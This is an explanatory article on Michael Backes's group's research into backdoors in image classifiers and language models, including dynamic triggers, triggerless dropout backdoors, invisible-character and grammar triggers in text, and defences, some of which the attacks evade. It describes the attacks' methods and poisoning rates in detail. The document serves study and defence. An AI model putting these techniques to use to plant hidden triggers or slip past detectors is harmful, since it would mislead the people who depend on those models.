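# Michael Backes's research on backdoor attacks against neural networks and language models

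## What a backdoor in a trained model is, and what Backes's group studied

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the program gives the right answers on many examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Usually the condition is that the input contains a trigger, which may be a small pattern in an image or a particular word in a sentence. The model does its job about as well as any other when the trigger is absent, but gives the output the attacker wants, known as the target label, when it is present.

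Michael Backes, a German computer scientist and the founding director of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, co-wrote at least ten papers on backdoors between 2020 and 2024. The early papers are mostly about image classifiers, and the later ones are increasingly about the large language models behind chat assistants. The standard example of a backdoor is a few years older and comes from New York University.

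### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) noted in *BadNets* that training a large network can take weeks of computing, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a finished model. They imagined a user who sends a trainer a network design and training data, and gets back the weights. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she tests the model on examples she has kept private and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold she has set.

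The user fixes the network's design, so the trainer can't simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's output. The weights of a single ordinary network have to handle both the normal task and the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed that this is possible. The trainer copies a random selection of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network on the full training set plus the copies. The network learns the trigger as it would any other feature that predicts a label.

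Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, the earliest of the backdoor papers with Backes as a co-author, write the stamping step as a formula:

A(x, t, κ) = t · κ + x · (1 − κ)

Here x is the image, t is the trigger, and κ is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones. Where the mask is one, the trigger's pixels replace the image's; elsewhere the image is unchanged. Salem and colleagues illustrate BadNets with a white square that is always in the top left corner, so t and κ are constants and the trigger is static. Salem and colleagues' own attacks use dynamic triggers, which vary in pattern and location.

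Gu and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They tested all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On digits with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

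They acknowledge that recognizing digits is a toy problem. Their more realistic test used photographs of American traffic signs, and one of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

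The user's test misses the backdoor because her test images contain no triggers, and the network works almost normally on ordinary images. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. If she knew the trigger, she could expose the backdoor with a handful of images, but she does not, and there are far too many possible patterns, sizes and positions to try them all.

Inspecting the inside of the network is not a reliable way to detect a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network that served only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, only groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) that became active when the trigger was present. They had also designed the trigger themselves, so they could compare the network's activity with and without it,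 which no user could do.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness instead of exploiting an accidental one, and so can choose a trigger that is convenient or inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are designed to recognise inputs with a particular property and treat them differently.

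### Three measures, and why zero is the wrong baseline

In an invented example, a network that sorts animal photographs into ten classes is trained on 10,000 pictures. An attacker adds 100 copies of these pictures, each marked with a small square and labeled "cat". The poisoning rate, the ratio of manipulated to clean training data, is 100 to 10,000, or 1%.

The tester has 1,000 ordinary photographs, 100 of each animal. A network without a backdoor classifies 920 of them correctly and the backdoored network 910, so their clean accuracies (called "utility" in some papers) are 92% and 91%. The tester then puts the square on all 1,000 photographs. The backdoored network classifies 970 of them as "cat", which is an attack success rate of 97%.

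Poisoning rates are not always directly comparable between papers. Gu and colleagues add stamped copies to the training set and keep the originals, so copying every image would give a rate of 100% relative to the clean data but 50% relative to the final set. Other teams stamp some of the originals instead. In the digit experiments, the attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, whereas later papers commonly use 1%.

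The attack success rate can be above zero even when a network has no backdoor. Suppose the tester shows the same 1,000 stamped photographs to the network without a backdoor, which never saw the square in training and is unaffected by it. It will still label about 100 of them "cat", because 100 of the photographs show cats. It recognises perhaps 92 of those and mistakes 8 other animals for cats, which gives it an attack success rate of 10%.

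Measurements on real data confirm this. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, which Backes also co-wrote, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran triggered test images through models that had no backdoor. On four datasets with ten classes each, these clean models had attack success rates between 0.042 and 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with a hundred classes, the rates fell to between 0.012 and 0.029, as expected when the target label covers about one image in a hundred. An attack success rate of 15% on a ten-class problem is therefore close to a failure. A tester can lower the baseline by removing the images whose correct label is already the target label. In the invented case, that leaves 8 mistakes in 900 photographs, which is under 1%.

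### Where the attacker stands

How worrying a high success rate is depends on what the attacker had to control to achieve it. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker can control, such as the data, the training process or the prompt.

An attacker who only supplies training data can add examples to a collection that others will train on, but cannot choose the network or its settings. An attacker who runs the training can do far more. Gu and colleagues allowed this attacker to alter the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or even write the weights by hand, as long as the resulting model had the agreed design and passed the user's accuracy test. Salem and colleagues also begin with an attacker who controls training, then consider one who can only poison the data. An attack that still works through poisoned data alone is more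 worrying, because many more people can contribute data than can run the training.

Users often retrain part of a downloaded model for a task of their own, which might remove a backdoor planted by its publisher. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's score dropped to 61.6%, while the other network scored 70.2%.

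The backdoor therefore still worked in a weaker form. It caused the network to make more mistakes, but the attacker could no longer choose which ones. The publisher can strengthen the effect before releasing the model by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice.

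Language models have made it possible to plant a backdoor without any training. Some services let outsiders customise a general assistant by writing standing instructions, which the model reads before it answers a user. Whoever writes those instructions can hide a conditional rule among them. The model's weights don't change, and the backdoor exists only in the customised assistant. A team including Backes studied these instruction backdoors in 2024.

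A less obvious attacker is the seller of condensed training data. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a tiny synthetic one, for instance 50,000 photographs into 100 artificial images, so that others can train on it with less computation. Liu and colleagues asked whether a dishonest distillation service could plant a backdoor in models that its customers train themselves. The usual method of adding a trigger to some of the training images hardly works on so small a set. With 1% poisoning, one of the 100 images carries the trigger, and the attack success rate was 0.152, little better than the clean models' scores. A customer could also check all 100 images for a trigger.

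They therefore moved the attack into the distillation itself. Their simpler version stamps a white two-by-two-pixel patch on some of the original photographs before distillation starts. It reached success rates of 0.692 and 0.712 in two settings but failed in others, probably because distillation discards part of the trigger. The stronger version, DoorPing, redesigns the trigger in every round of distillation. It adjusts the patch until it strongly activates a selected neuron near the network's output, stamps the new patch on 1% of the originals, and then updates the synthetic images.

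Most of DoorPing's success rates were above 0.95, but two settings came out at 0.811 and 0.693, so the abstract overstates the results by calling them "close to 1.0" in all cases. Accuracy on clean data barely changed; in one typical setting it was 0.635, against 0.649 without an attack. Liu and colleagues tried nine defences and judged that none of them stopped the attack effectively. The attack normally works only if the customer trains the same type of network that the service used for the distillation. With one of the two distillation methods, the backdoor mostly failed to carry over to other types.

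### Backes's part, and the order of the papers

According to his CISPA biography, Backes has been a professor at Saarland University since 2005 and has led CISPA in its present form since 2017. His earlier awards include several for privacy research and one for linking cryptography with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. In CISPA's *Research Group Backes*, he says his group currently focuses mainly on the intersection of information security and machine learning. The newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported on 24 September 2026 that he is leaving the centre (*Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa*).

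Backes wrote all the backdoor papers with other researchers and is not the first author of any of them. Yang Zhang, also of CISPA, co-wrote nearly all of them, and Ahmed Salem led several of the early ones.

The sequence of papers is easiest to follow in dblp, a computer science bibliography, under *Michael Backes 0001*. Salem, Rui Wen, Backes, Shiqing Ma and Zhang released the paper on dynamic triggers in March 2020 and presented it at a European security conference in 2022. In June 2020 Xiaoyi Chen, Salem, Backes, Ma and Zhang released BadNL, on text models; the 2021 conference version adds three authors. Salem led two more papers released in October 2020, one on a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input and the other on backdoors in autoencoders and generative networks, which produce images instead of sorting them. Kathrin Grosse, Backes and others published a journal article in 2022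 on a different question, why neural networks learn backdoors at all.

Later attacks targeted the ways people reuse large models. In October 2022, a team led by Xinyue Shen released a paper on the supply chain of image models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The distillation attack followed in January 2023. In October 2023, Hai Huang, Zhengyu Zhao, Backes, Yun Shen and Zhang released two papers, one on prompts for image models and one on composite backdoors, which split the trigger across the parts of a language model's prompt. The composite backdoor paper came out at a computational linguistics conference in 2024. Rui Zhang and colleagues presented the instruction backdoors at the USENIX Security Symposium the same year. A paper from October 2024 returned to images, with a backdoor that makes people invisible to software that estimates human poses.

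## Image classifiers: triggers that change, and a backdoor without a trigger

A defender who has one image with a static trigger has most of what she needs to remove the backdoor. She can copy the white square, add it to her own clean photographs, label them correctly and retrain the model until the square no longer affects its predictions. A static trigger also puts the same pattern in the same place in all the attacker's images, and many automated defences of the time relied on this. Salem and colleagues therefore made their triggers dynamic.

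Their attacks still use the insertion formula A(x, t, κ) = t · κ + x · (1 − κ), but the trigger t and the mask κ now take new values for each image x. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger's value there is 0.9. If the mask is 1 at that pixel, the result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, so the trigger replaces the original value. If the mask is 0, the result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the pixel is unchanged. A static trigger would set this pixel to 0.9 in every triggered image. A dynamic trigger might set it to 0.9 in one image and 0.35 in the next, and leave it unchanged in a third, where the patch is elsewhere.

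### Three ways to vary the trigger

In the simplest method, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills a small square with random brightness values for each image and puts it in one of several preset locations, four in the main experiments. The rest is ordinary data poisoning and requires no control over training. Because every square is different, the network can't memorise a single pattern, and presumably learns to react to a square of noise in any of the four locations.

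Salem and colleagues also wanted a backdoor for every label at once, so that the attacker could choose the output for each image. Because the patch's pattern is random, it can't indicate which label the attacker wants, so they used its location instead. They divided the image into one region per label, with no location shared between labels, and let the patch move up and down within its region. A patch in the top left might mean "airplane", for example, and one beside it "truck".

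Random patterns are also not necessarily the ones a network learns most easily. The second method, the Backdoor Generating Network or BaN, replaces them with patterns from a small neural network. This generator takes a list of random numbers and turns it into a trigger. The attacker trains it together with the classifier, repeating these steps:

1. The classifier labels a batch of clean images, and the attacker computes the clean loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct labels.
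2. The generator produces a trigger for each image, and the attacker inserts these triggers at random permitted locations.
3. The classifier labels the triggered images, and the attacker computes the backdoor loss, which measures how far the answers are from the target label.
4. The attacker adjusts the classifier to reduce the sum of the two losses, and the generator to reduce the backdoor loss alone.

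The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator competes with a second network trained to detect its fakes. In BaN, the generator instead cooperates with the classifier. The generator learns to produce patterns that the classifier can easily link to the target label, while the classifier learns to respond to them. Nothing in the losses rewards variety, and on handwritten digits the generator produced triggers that looked almost the same, which defeats the purpose of a dynamic trigger. The team fixed this by randomly blanking some of the generator's outputs, which made the patterns clearly different without reducing performance.

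BaN still needs a separate region for each label, because its generator does not receive the target label as input. The third method, conditional BaN (c-BaN), adds the label as a second input. The generator can then produce one family of patterns for "airplane" and another for "truck", and either can appear at any of the permitted locations, because the pattern now indicates the label instead of the location.

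### Results and costs

The team tested the methods on three image collections: MNIST, with 70,000 handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes; and CelebA, from which they took 20,000 celebrity portraits. For CelebA they built eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. All three methods had an attack success rate of about 100% on every collection, even with a backdoor for every label.

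The attacks barely changed accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with every label a target, accuracy was 92% for Random Backdoor, 92.1% for BaN and 92% for c-BaN, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. On MNIST, the largest loss was one percentage point. On CelebA, Random Backdoor and BaN did about 2% better than the clean model, which reached only 70%. Salem and colleagues suspect that the extra training on triggered images kept the network from overfitting its small training set.

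These results required a lot of manipulated data. On MNIST, c-BaN needed triggers in 30% of all training images to work perfectly, and with fewer, its success rate began to fall. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared the settings of published image backdoors and found that several teams had tested rates of 2% or lower. They call large poisoning rates somewhat unrealistic, because so much false data can make the model worse at its ordinary task.

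An attacker who trains the generator in advance only needs to poison the classifier's training data. Salem and colleagues trained BaN and c-BaN on CIFAR-10, used the generators to make triggers for MNIST, and added the triggered digits to another model's training data. The success rate was still 100%, and the necessary poisoning rate fell to about 10%. However, an attacker using this version can no longer tailor the classifier's training to evade a particular defence.

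The dynamic triggers also work well only when their possible locations are limited. Raising the number of locations from four to eight to 16 made no difference, but when the team allowed every possible location, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped sharply. On MNIST, c-BaN needed a patch of five by five pixels, about 3% of the image, for perfect attack success, whereas BadNets had worked with a single pixel.

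A large trigger can be faint, though. The attacker can blend the trigger into the photograph instead of replacing pixels, for example with 10% trigger and 90% photograph. The pixel from the earlier example would then change from 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. With a trigger as large as the whole CIFAR-10 picture, this faint version still succeeded 100% of the time and was hard to see. Small patches on MNIST needed a blend with at least 50% trigger.

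### Did the attacks really bypass the defences?

Salem and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attacks bypass five leading defences. Their measurements support this for two of the five and are more mixed for the other three.

For each label, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that makes a trained model assign that label to every input, then checks whether any of these patterns is unusual compared with the rest. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) sets individual neurons to different activation levels and checks whether any of them can push the output towards a particular label. Neither method found a backdoor in any of the dynamic models. In several cases, Neural Cleanse scored a backdoored model as less suspicious than a clean one.

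The changing triggers may not have been responsible. The team ran these tests only on models with a backdoor for every label, which they acknowledge makes detection harder in itself. A method that searches for one label that differs from the rest is less likely to work when all ten have a backdoor. Testing static triggers for every label, or dynamic triggers for only one, would have separated the two explanations.

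The results for MNTD contradict the abstract more directly. This defence trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a meta-classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on a set of test inputs. Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers. The average suspicion score fell from 67 for static backdoors to about 3 or less for dynamic ones, which they present as an advantage of their methods. But detection depends on how the score compares with the alarm threshold, and at the default threshold, 98% of the meta-classifiers still detected Random Backdoor, 74% detected BaN and 98% detected c-BaN. A version of c-BaN adapted to this defence reduced detection to 2%.

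The other two defences examine each input as it arrives. STRIP blends a suspect image with several clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. A clean photograph of a dog will produce varied predictions when mixed with ships and frogs, whereas an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the same label. To evade STRIP, the team halved the strength of the trigger patterns during training, and on MNIST they moved the patches from the empty corners to the middle, where they overlap with the digit. The predictions for triggered images then varied about as much as those for clean images, but only for some of the target labels. STRIP still works for the other labels, but an attacker who can choose among labels could use the ones where it fails, or keep trying new triggers until one gets through.

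Februus tries to repair the image. It uses a heat map to find the region that most influenced the prediction, removes that region if its influence is large enough, and fills the hole with plausible content from a generative network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.25% for static triggers, but with dynamic triggers the rate was still 80.5% for Random Backdoor, 81.7% for BaN and 72% for c-BaN. This is the paper's clearest evidence that dynamic triggers are harder to stop, although the team could test Februus on only one dataset.

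Much simpler processing of the images was about as effective against c-BaN. Padding each image with a black border and randomly cropping it back to its original size reduced the success rate to 73.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7%. Shrinking the images and enlarging them again reduced the success rate further, to between 57% and 67%, but lowered accuracy by more than 15%.

Salem and colleagues also proposed a defence that passes every image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, before classification. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should rebuild digits and faces well but lose an unfamiliar patch. On MNIST, this stopped c-BaN and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, whose images are more detailed, it reduced clean accuracy by 4.8% and the attack's success rate by only 25%, so roughly three quarters of the attacks still succeeded.

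### A backdoor with no trigger in the input

All these input-checking defences rely on the attacker adding something to the image. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) moved the condition that activates the backdoor from the image into the model. Their attack uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off random neurons at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them.

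The attacker picks a target neuron, in most experiments a single one in the second-to-last layer. Training is mostly normal, but for some batches of images the attacker switches off the target neuron and replaces the correct labels with the target label. The network learns to work normally when this neuron is on and to output the target label for any image when it is off. After training, the attacker leaves dropout running at a very low rate, such as 0.1%, and sends the same unaltered image repeatedly until the neuron happens to switch off.

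If R is the drop rate and the attacker has chosen N target neurons in one layer, the probability that all of them are dropped in a given query is Rᴺ. At a rate of 0.1%, that is one query in 1,000 for one neuron and one in a million for two. With one neuron, the probability of at least one success in n queries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 39% after 500 queries, 78% after 1,500 and 92% after 2,500. On CIFAR-10, Salem and colleagues measured about 46%, 80% and 92%.

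They warn that randomness in training can make results deviate from the formula, but most of the gap probably has a simpler cause, which is that they count success over the whole test set. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to the target class, so they count as successes from the start. If the formula applies only to the other nine tenths, the overall prediction becomes 45%, 80% and 93%, almost exactly what they measured.

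The "perfect" success rate in the paper's abstract is therefore the share of images for which at least one of 5,000 attempts produced the target label, which is a different measure from the 100% reported for the dynamic attacks. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, by between 0.2% and 1.1% on the three datasets. Raising the drop rate makes the attack faster but the model erratic. At a rate of 10% on CelebA, fewer than 500 queries were enough, but at most about 35% of the images kept a consistent label over repeated queries, not counting the queries that activated the backdoor.

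The attacker also can't choose when the backdoor activates, and every other user's query has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of activating it. But an attacker who fixes the starting value of the model's random number generator and counts all queries could predict which query will activate the backdoor and succeed with a single query. The attacker could also stop just before that query, so that the next user gets the wrong answer.

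The attack's main weakness is that dropout has to stay on after deployment. Developers normally use dropout only in training, so a buyer who runs the model in the standard way unknowingly disables the backdoor. The attack suits someone who operates the model as a service or also supplies the software that runs it. Salem and colleagues argue that defences that look for triggers, such as Neural Cleanse and STRIP, can't find this backdoor. This is plausible, but they did not test either one against it.

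### TrojAI and later work on detection

The paper on dynamic triggers and BadNL, the team's work on text, both acknowledge funding from TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA. TrojAI started in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. Its many authors include Shiqing Ma, who also co-wrote the paper on dynamic triggers.

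They conclude that detection is feasible but removal remains unsolved, because a defender can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain that it is gone. Clean models also set off false alarms, since they often learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows to grassy backgrounds, that behave much like planted triggers.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. It works backwards from a model to a pattern that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. In the image classification rounds, the best inversion methods had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. But many of the early rounds used simple attacks. The triggers in the image rounds were mainly coloured polygons and colour filters, so the scores are weak evidence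 of how well inversion would work on patterns from a generator such as BaN.

Reese and colleagues note that inversion assumes a small trigger that is consistent in the network's internal features, and that it struggles when several triggers lead to the same label. Triggers that look different as pixels may still produce a similar signal inside the network, since the network has to map them all to one label. FeatureRE, a method from the programme, searches for this signal as well as for a visible pattern. It identified backdoored models with 93% accuracy in tests that included WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture instead of adding a patch.

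Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, detect backdoors without looking inside the model. They start with a random trigger, apply it to a few clean images and measure how strongly it pushes the model's output towards a target label. Then they change the trigger slightly, for instance by moving it or altering a pixel, and keep the change if the effect grows. Early in the search they sometimes keep a weaker trigger too, to avoid getting stuck. They report almost perfect detection across patches, blended images, colour filters, warps and invisible learned patterns. The search does not have to recover the attacker's own trigger, because any pattern that reliably forces one label is reason enough to reject the model. However, the method depends on the backdoor working reliably, and according to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), dynamic backdoors with a deliberately lower success rate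 can evade it.

Other researchers have returned to cleaning the input, as Februus did. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested their method, TRIM, on several kinds of attack, including ones that compute a separate trigger for every image. TRIM divides an image into regions, sets aside the large ones that probably show the main object, and repaints the others one at a time. It marks a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the model's prediction, then repaints all the suspicious regions together. In the best cases, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.16% and kept clean accuracy at 87.87%. TRIM can fail when an image contains two triggers and the stronger one determines the prediction, because repainting the weaker one then changes nothing.

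## Text models: triggers hidden in characters, words and grammar

An attacker can blend a faint trigger into a photograph because every pixel is a number, but words can't be blended in this way. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) describe further obstacles. A patch in the corner of a photograph usually leaves the main object intact, but a text has no obviously unimportant part, and changing a single letter can turn "not worth seeing" into "now worth seeing". Language models are also sensitive to word order, so the position of a trigger needs more care than in an image.

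The attacker in BadNL supplies poisoned training data but does not control the training or know which type of network the victim will use. Most of the experiments attack sentiment classifiers, which judge how favourable a review is. The film reviews in IMDB are labelled positive or negative, while the Amazon product reviews and the single-sentence film reviews in SST-5 have five grades. The team trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB and Amazon. For SST-5 they fine-tuned BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of general text. Because each dataset was used with only one type of network, it is hard to tell whether the dataset or the network explains a difference in results.

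### Misspellings and invisible characters

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks them up in a fixed vocabulary. A simple tokenizer replaces every word it can't find with the same "unknown" token. BadChar, the character-level attack, takes advantage of this. Its basic version misspells a word at the start, middle or end of the text by changing up to three letters at random. The misspellings vary, but any that isn't a real word becomes the same unknown token, which the model can learn to link to the target label. With the trigger at the end, the attack success rate was 98.9% on IMDB, 92.3% on Amazon and 99.8% on SST-5.

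Readers notice misspellings, so the subtler version inserts characters that take up no space on the screen. The word looks normal but the tokenizer no longer recognises it. This raised the success rates to 99.9%, 99.3% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1% on IMDB and Amazon and rose by 1.5% on SST-5.

A customer's accidental typo in the right position could also produce an unknown word and activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

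The unknown-token explanation also fits the LSTM better than BERT. *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020) notes that BERT splits words into smaller pieces, so a typo does not simply become an unknown word. Invisible characters may not reach the model at all, because Hugging Face's BERT code, published on docs.rs, has an option to delete control characters before tokenization. The 100% success rate on SST-5 probably depended on a set-up that left these characters in.

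### Words that fit the sentence

The basic version of BadWord inserts the same word into every poisoned text or replaces an existing word with it. This works almost perfectly, especially with a rare word. A common word is less noticeable, but it also appears in many clean texts with other labels, so it is harder for the model to learn as a trigger.

A fixed word stands out when someone reads many poisoned texts, so the team also developed a method that chooses a different word for each text. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, and unlike words, embeddings can be blended. The attacker picks a hidden trigger word and then does the following for each text:

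1. A language model predicts a word that would fit the chosen position.
2. The attacker mixes the embedding of this word, e₁, with the embedding of the hidden trigger word, e₂, using the formula e = λe₁ + (1−λ)e₂.
3. The attacker looks for real words with embeddings close to e. The two closest are discarded, because they are normally the two words that went into the mixture.
4. From the remaining candidates, the attacker takes the closest one that is the same part of speech as the predicted word.

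The weight λ is between 0 and 1. If the embeddings had only two numbers, with e₁ = (0.8, 0.2) and e₂ = (0.2, 0.6), then λ = 0.5 would give (0.5, 0.4), halfway between them. Lowering λ to 0.25 would give (0.35, 0.5), which is closer to the hidden trigger word.

Raising λ makes the trigger fit the sentence better but harder to learn. On IMDB, the attack success rate was close to 100% in all three positions at λ = 0.25, but the chosen words were so close to the hidden trigger word that they lost the meaning of the original. At λ = 0.5, the success rate was 96.5% at the start of the text and 95.3% at the end, with losses in clean accuracy of 1.6% and 3.5%. Chen and colleagues considered this the best compromise. At λ = 1, where the trigger is simply the word that fits the context, the success rate dropped to 50.3%. A clean model would score about the same if the test included the half of IMDB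 reviews that already have the target label, so there was probably no working backdoor.

For the third kind of BadWord trigger, the attacker replaces a word with the rarest of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and the model learns to associate unusual wording, rather than a particular word, with the target label. With the trigger at the end, this succeeded 96.7% of the time on IMDB, 93.3% on Amazon and 90.0% on SST-5. Chen and colleagues call the replacements synonyms, but in one of their examples "offers" becomes "denies". This can happen because opposites also occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

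### Sentences, tenses and voices

The basic version of BadSentence adds a fixed, neutral sentence or replaces a clause with it. It succeeded almost 100% of the time, but the same sentence in many reviews is easy to notice. The subtler version keeps the content but changes the verbs in one sentence to an unusual tense, in most experiments the future perfect continuous ("will have been waiting"). The success rate was 97.3% on Amazon and nearly 100% on the other two datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2%. The tense always adds the same auxiliary verbs, so this trigger varies less than it seems to, and the model may simply have learned those words.

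Common tenses make worse triggers than rare ones, as with single words. When the team repeated the attack with the present perfect ("has waited"), which appears in 44% of IMDB reviews, the success rate and clean accuracy on IMDB both dropped by about 10%. On SST-5, where 5.3% of the texts contain this tense, the success rate fell by 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for their results with the passive voice. The passive trigger reached 99.8% on SST-5, where 0.7% of the data contains passives, and 94.1% on IMDB, where 3.0% does. But frequency can't be the whole reason, because the present perfect was more common in SST-5 than the passive was in IMDB and still worked better. The difference between BERT and the LSTM, or between single sentences and long reviews, probably matters too.

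### How much poison the attack needs

In the main experiments, the attacker adds a poisoned copy of every training text, which the team calls a poisoning rate of 100%. Half of the final training set is therefore poisoned, which is more than most real attackers could contribute.

Separate tests on SST-5 are more worrying. The team looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which an attack on BERT still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Invisible characters needed poisoned copies equal to 3% of the clean data, a change of tense needed 4% and mixed words needed 6%. The basic triggers reached 100% success with only 2%. Attacks on the LSTM were less consistent. With invisible characters on IMDB at a rate of 10%, success ranged from 71.8% to 100% depending on the position and number of characters.

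### What human readers noticed

To test whether the triggers changed a text's meaning, the team took 100 pairs of original and triggered texts for each of seven trigger types. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated all 700 pairs. A pair scored 2 if the meaning was the same, 1 if the change was acceptable and 0 if it was significant.

The subtle triggers scored higher than the basic ones at every level, by 81.8% for characters, 215.7% for words and 166.6% for sentences. Invisible characters scored best. The percentage gains are large partly because the basic triggers scored low. The scale ends at 2, so a 215.7% gain means the fixed word averaged at most about 0.63.

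An automatic comparison of sentence embeddings ranked the triggers differently. All of them scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the character triggers scored lowest, presumably because the software processed the invisible characters, which the workers could not see.

The workers judged only the meaning of the texts. Someone checking the training data would also see the labels, and a scathing review marked "strongly positive" looks wrong even if the trigger is well hidden.

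### An unwanted sentence in a translation

Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that translates English into German. When the trigger is present, the model is supposed to translate the text normally and add a German sentence chosen by the attacker. The attack counts as successful only if the whole sentence appears. A clean model would practically never produce that sentence, so these success rates don't have the baseline problem of the sentiment tests.

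The team fine-tuned the model on about 4.6 million sentence pairs, plus poisoned examples equal to between 0.1% and 1% of that number. Invisible characters, mixed words and changes of tense all had success rates above 90%, while rare synonyms reached only 73%. The three successful triggers lowered translation quality by less than 0.2 points on BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a human one. The attack worked well from a poisoning rate of about 0.6%, or some 27,000 sentences.

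### Mutation testing

Chen and colleagues propose mutation testing, a defence that resembles STRIP, the method that blends a suspect image with clean ones. Mutation testing rewrites a suspect review to reverse its sentiment, for example by replacing "lousy" with "perfect", and compares the model's predictions before and after. The prediction for a clean review should change sharply. If the review contains a trigger that survives the rewriting, the model still predicts the target label.

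Inserting random words did not change the sentiment enough, so the team tried four methods designed to change it. They dropped one because it often deleted the trigger along with the rest of the sentence. For each rewritten version, they measured the distance between the old and new predictions, d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities the model assigns to label i before and after the change. They treated a text as suspicious if its average distance was small.

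On SST-5, the distances separated clean from triggered texts well, especially for fixed words and sentences. However, the team tested only the basic triggers and showed the results as distributions, without error rates. The results may not carry over to the subtle triggers, because a rewriting program could easily undo a change of tense or replace a carefully chosen word. Reversing the sentiment also doesn't help with a translation model. A later method, *BDMMT* (2023), alters the model instead of the text, and its tests include triggers based on writing style.

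### Cleaning up invisible characters

Many systems don't remove invisible characters before training or use, although doing so seems like an easy solution. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) use these characters for a benign purpose. Writers hide them in their texts to find out later whether someone trained a model on those texts. The team passed 130 such characters through six standard pipelines for cleaning training data. Five removed none of them, and the sixth removed seven.

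Nine of the ten tokenizers they tested also preserved all 130, often as several tokens each. Many modern tokenizers can represent any character, so they produce no unknown token for BadChar to exploit. But the invisible characters still reach the model and may even be a more distinctive signal. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, leaves it to the application to remove them.

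Deliberate cleaning restored 97% of the altered documents exactly in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text. But deleting every zero-width character can damage emoji and text in Indian scripts, according to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026). It also does not remove visible letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones, which *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used as triggers. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a scanner for invisible characters missed such a trigger every time, while a detector of garbled text caught it 70% of the time.

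### Finding triggers that have no fixed words

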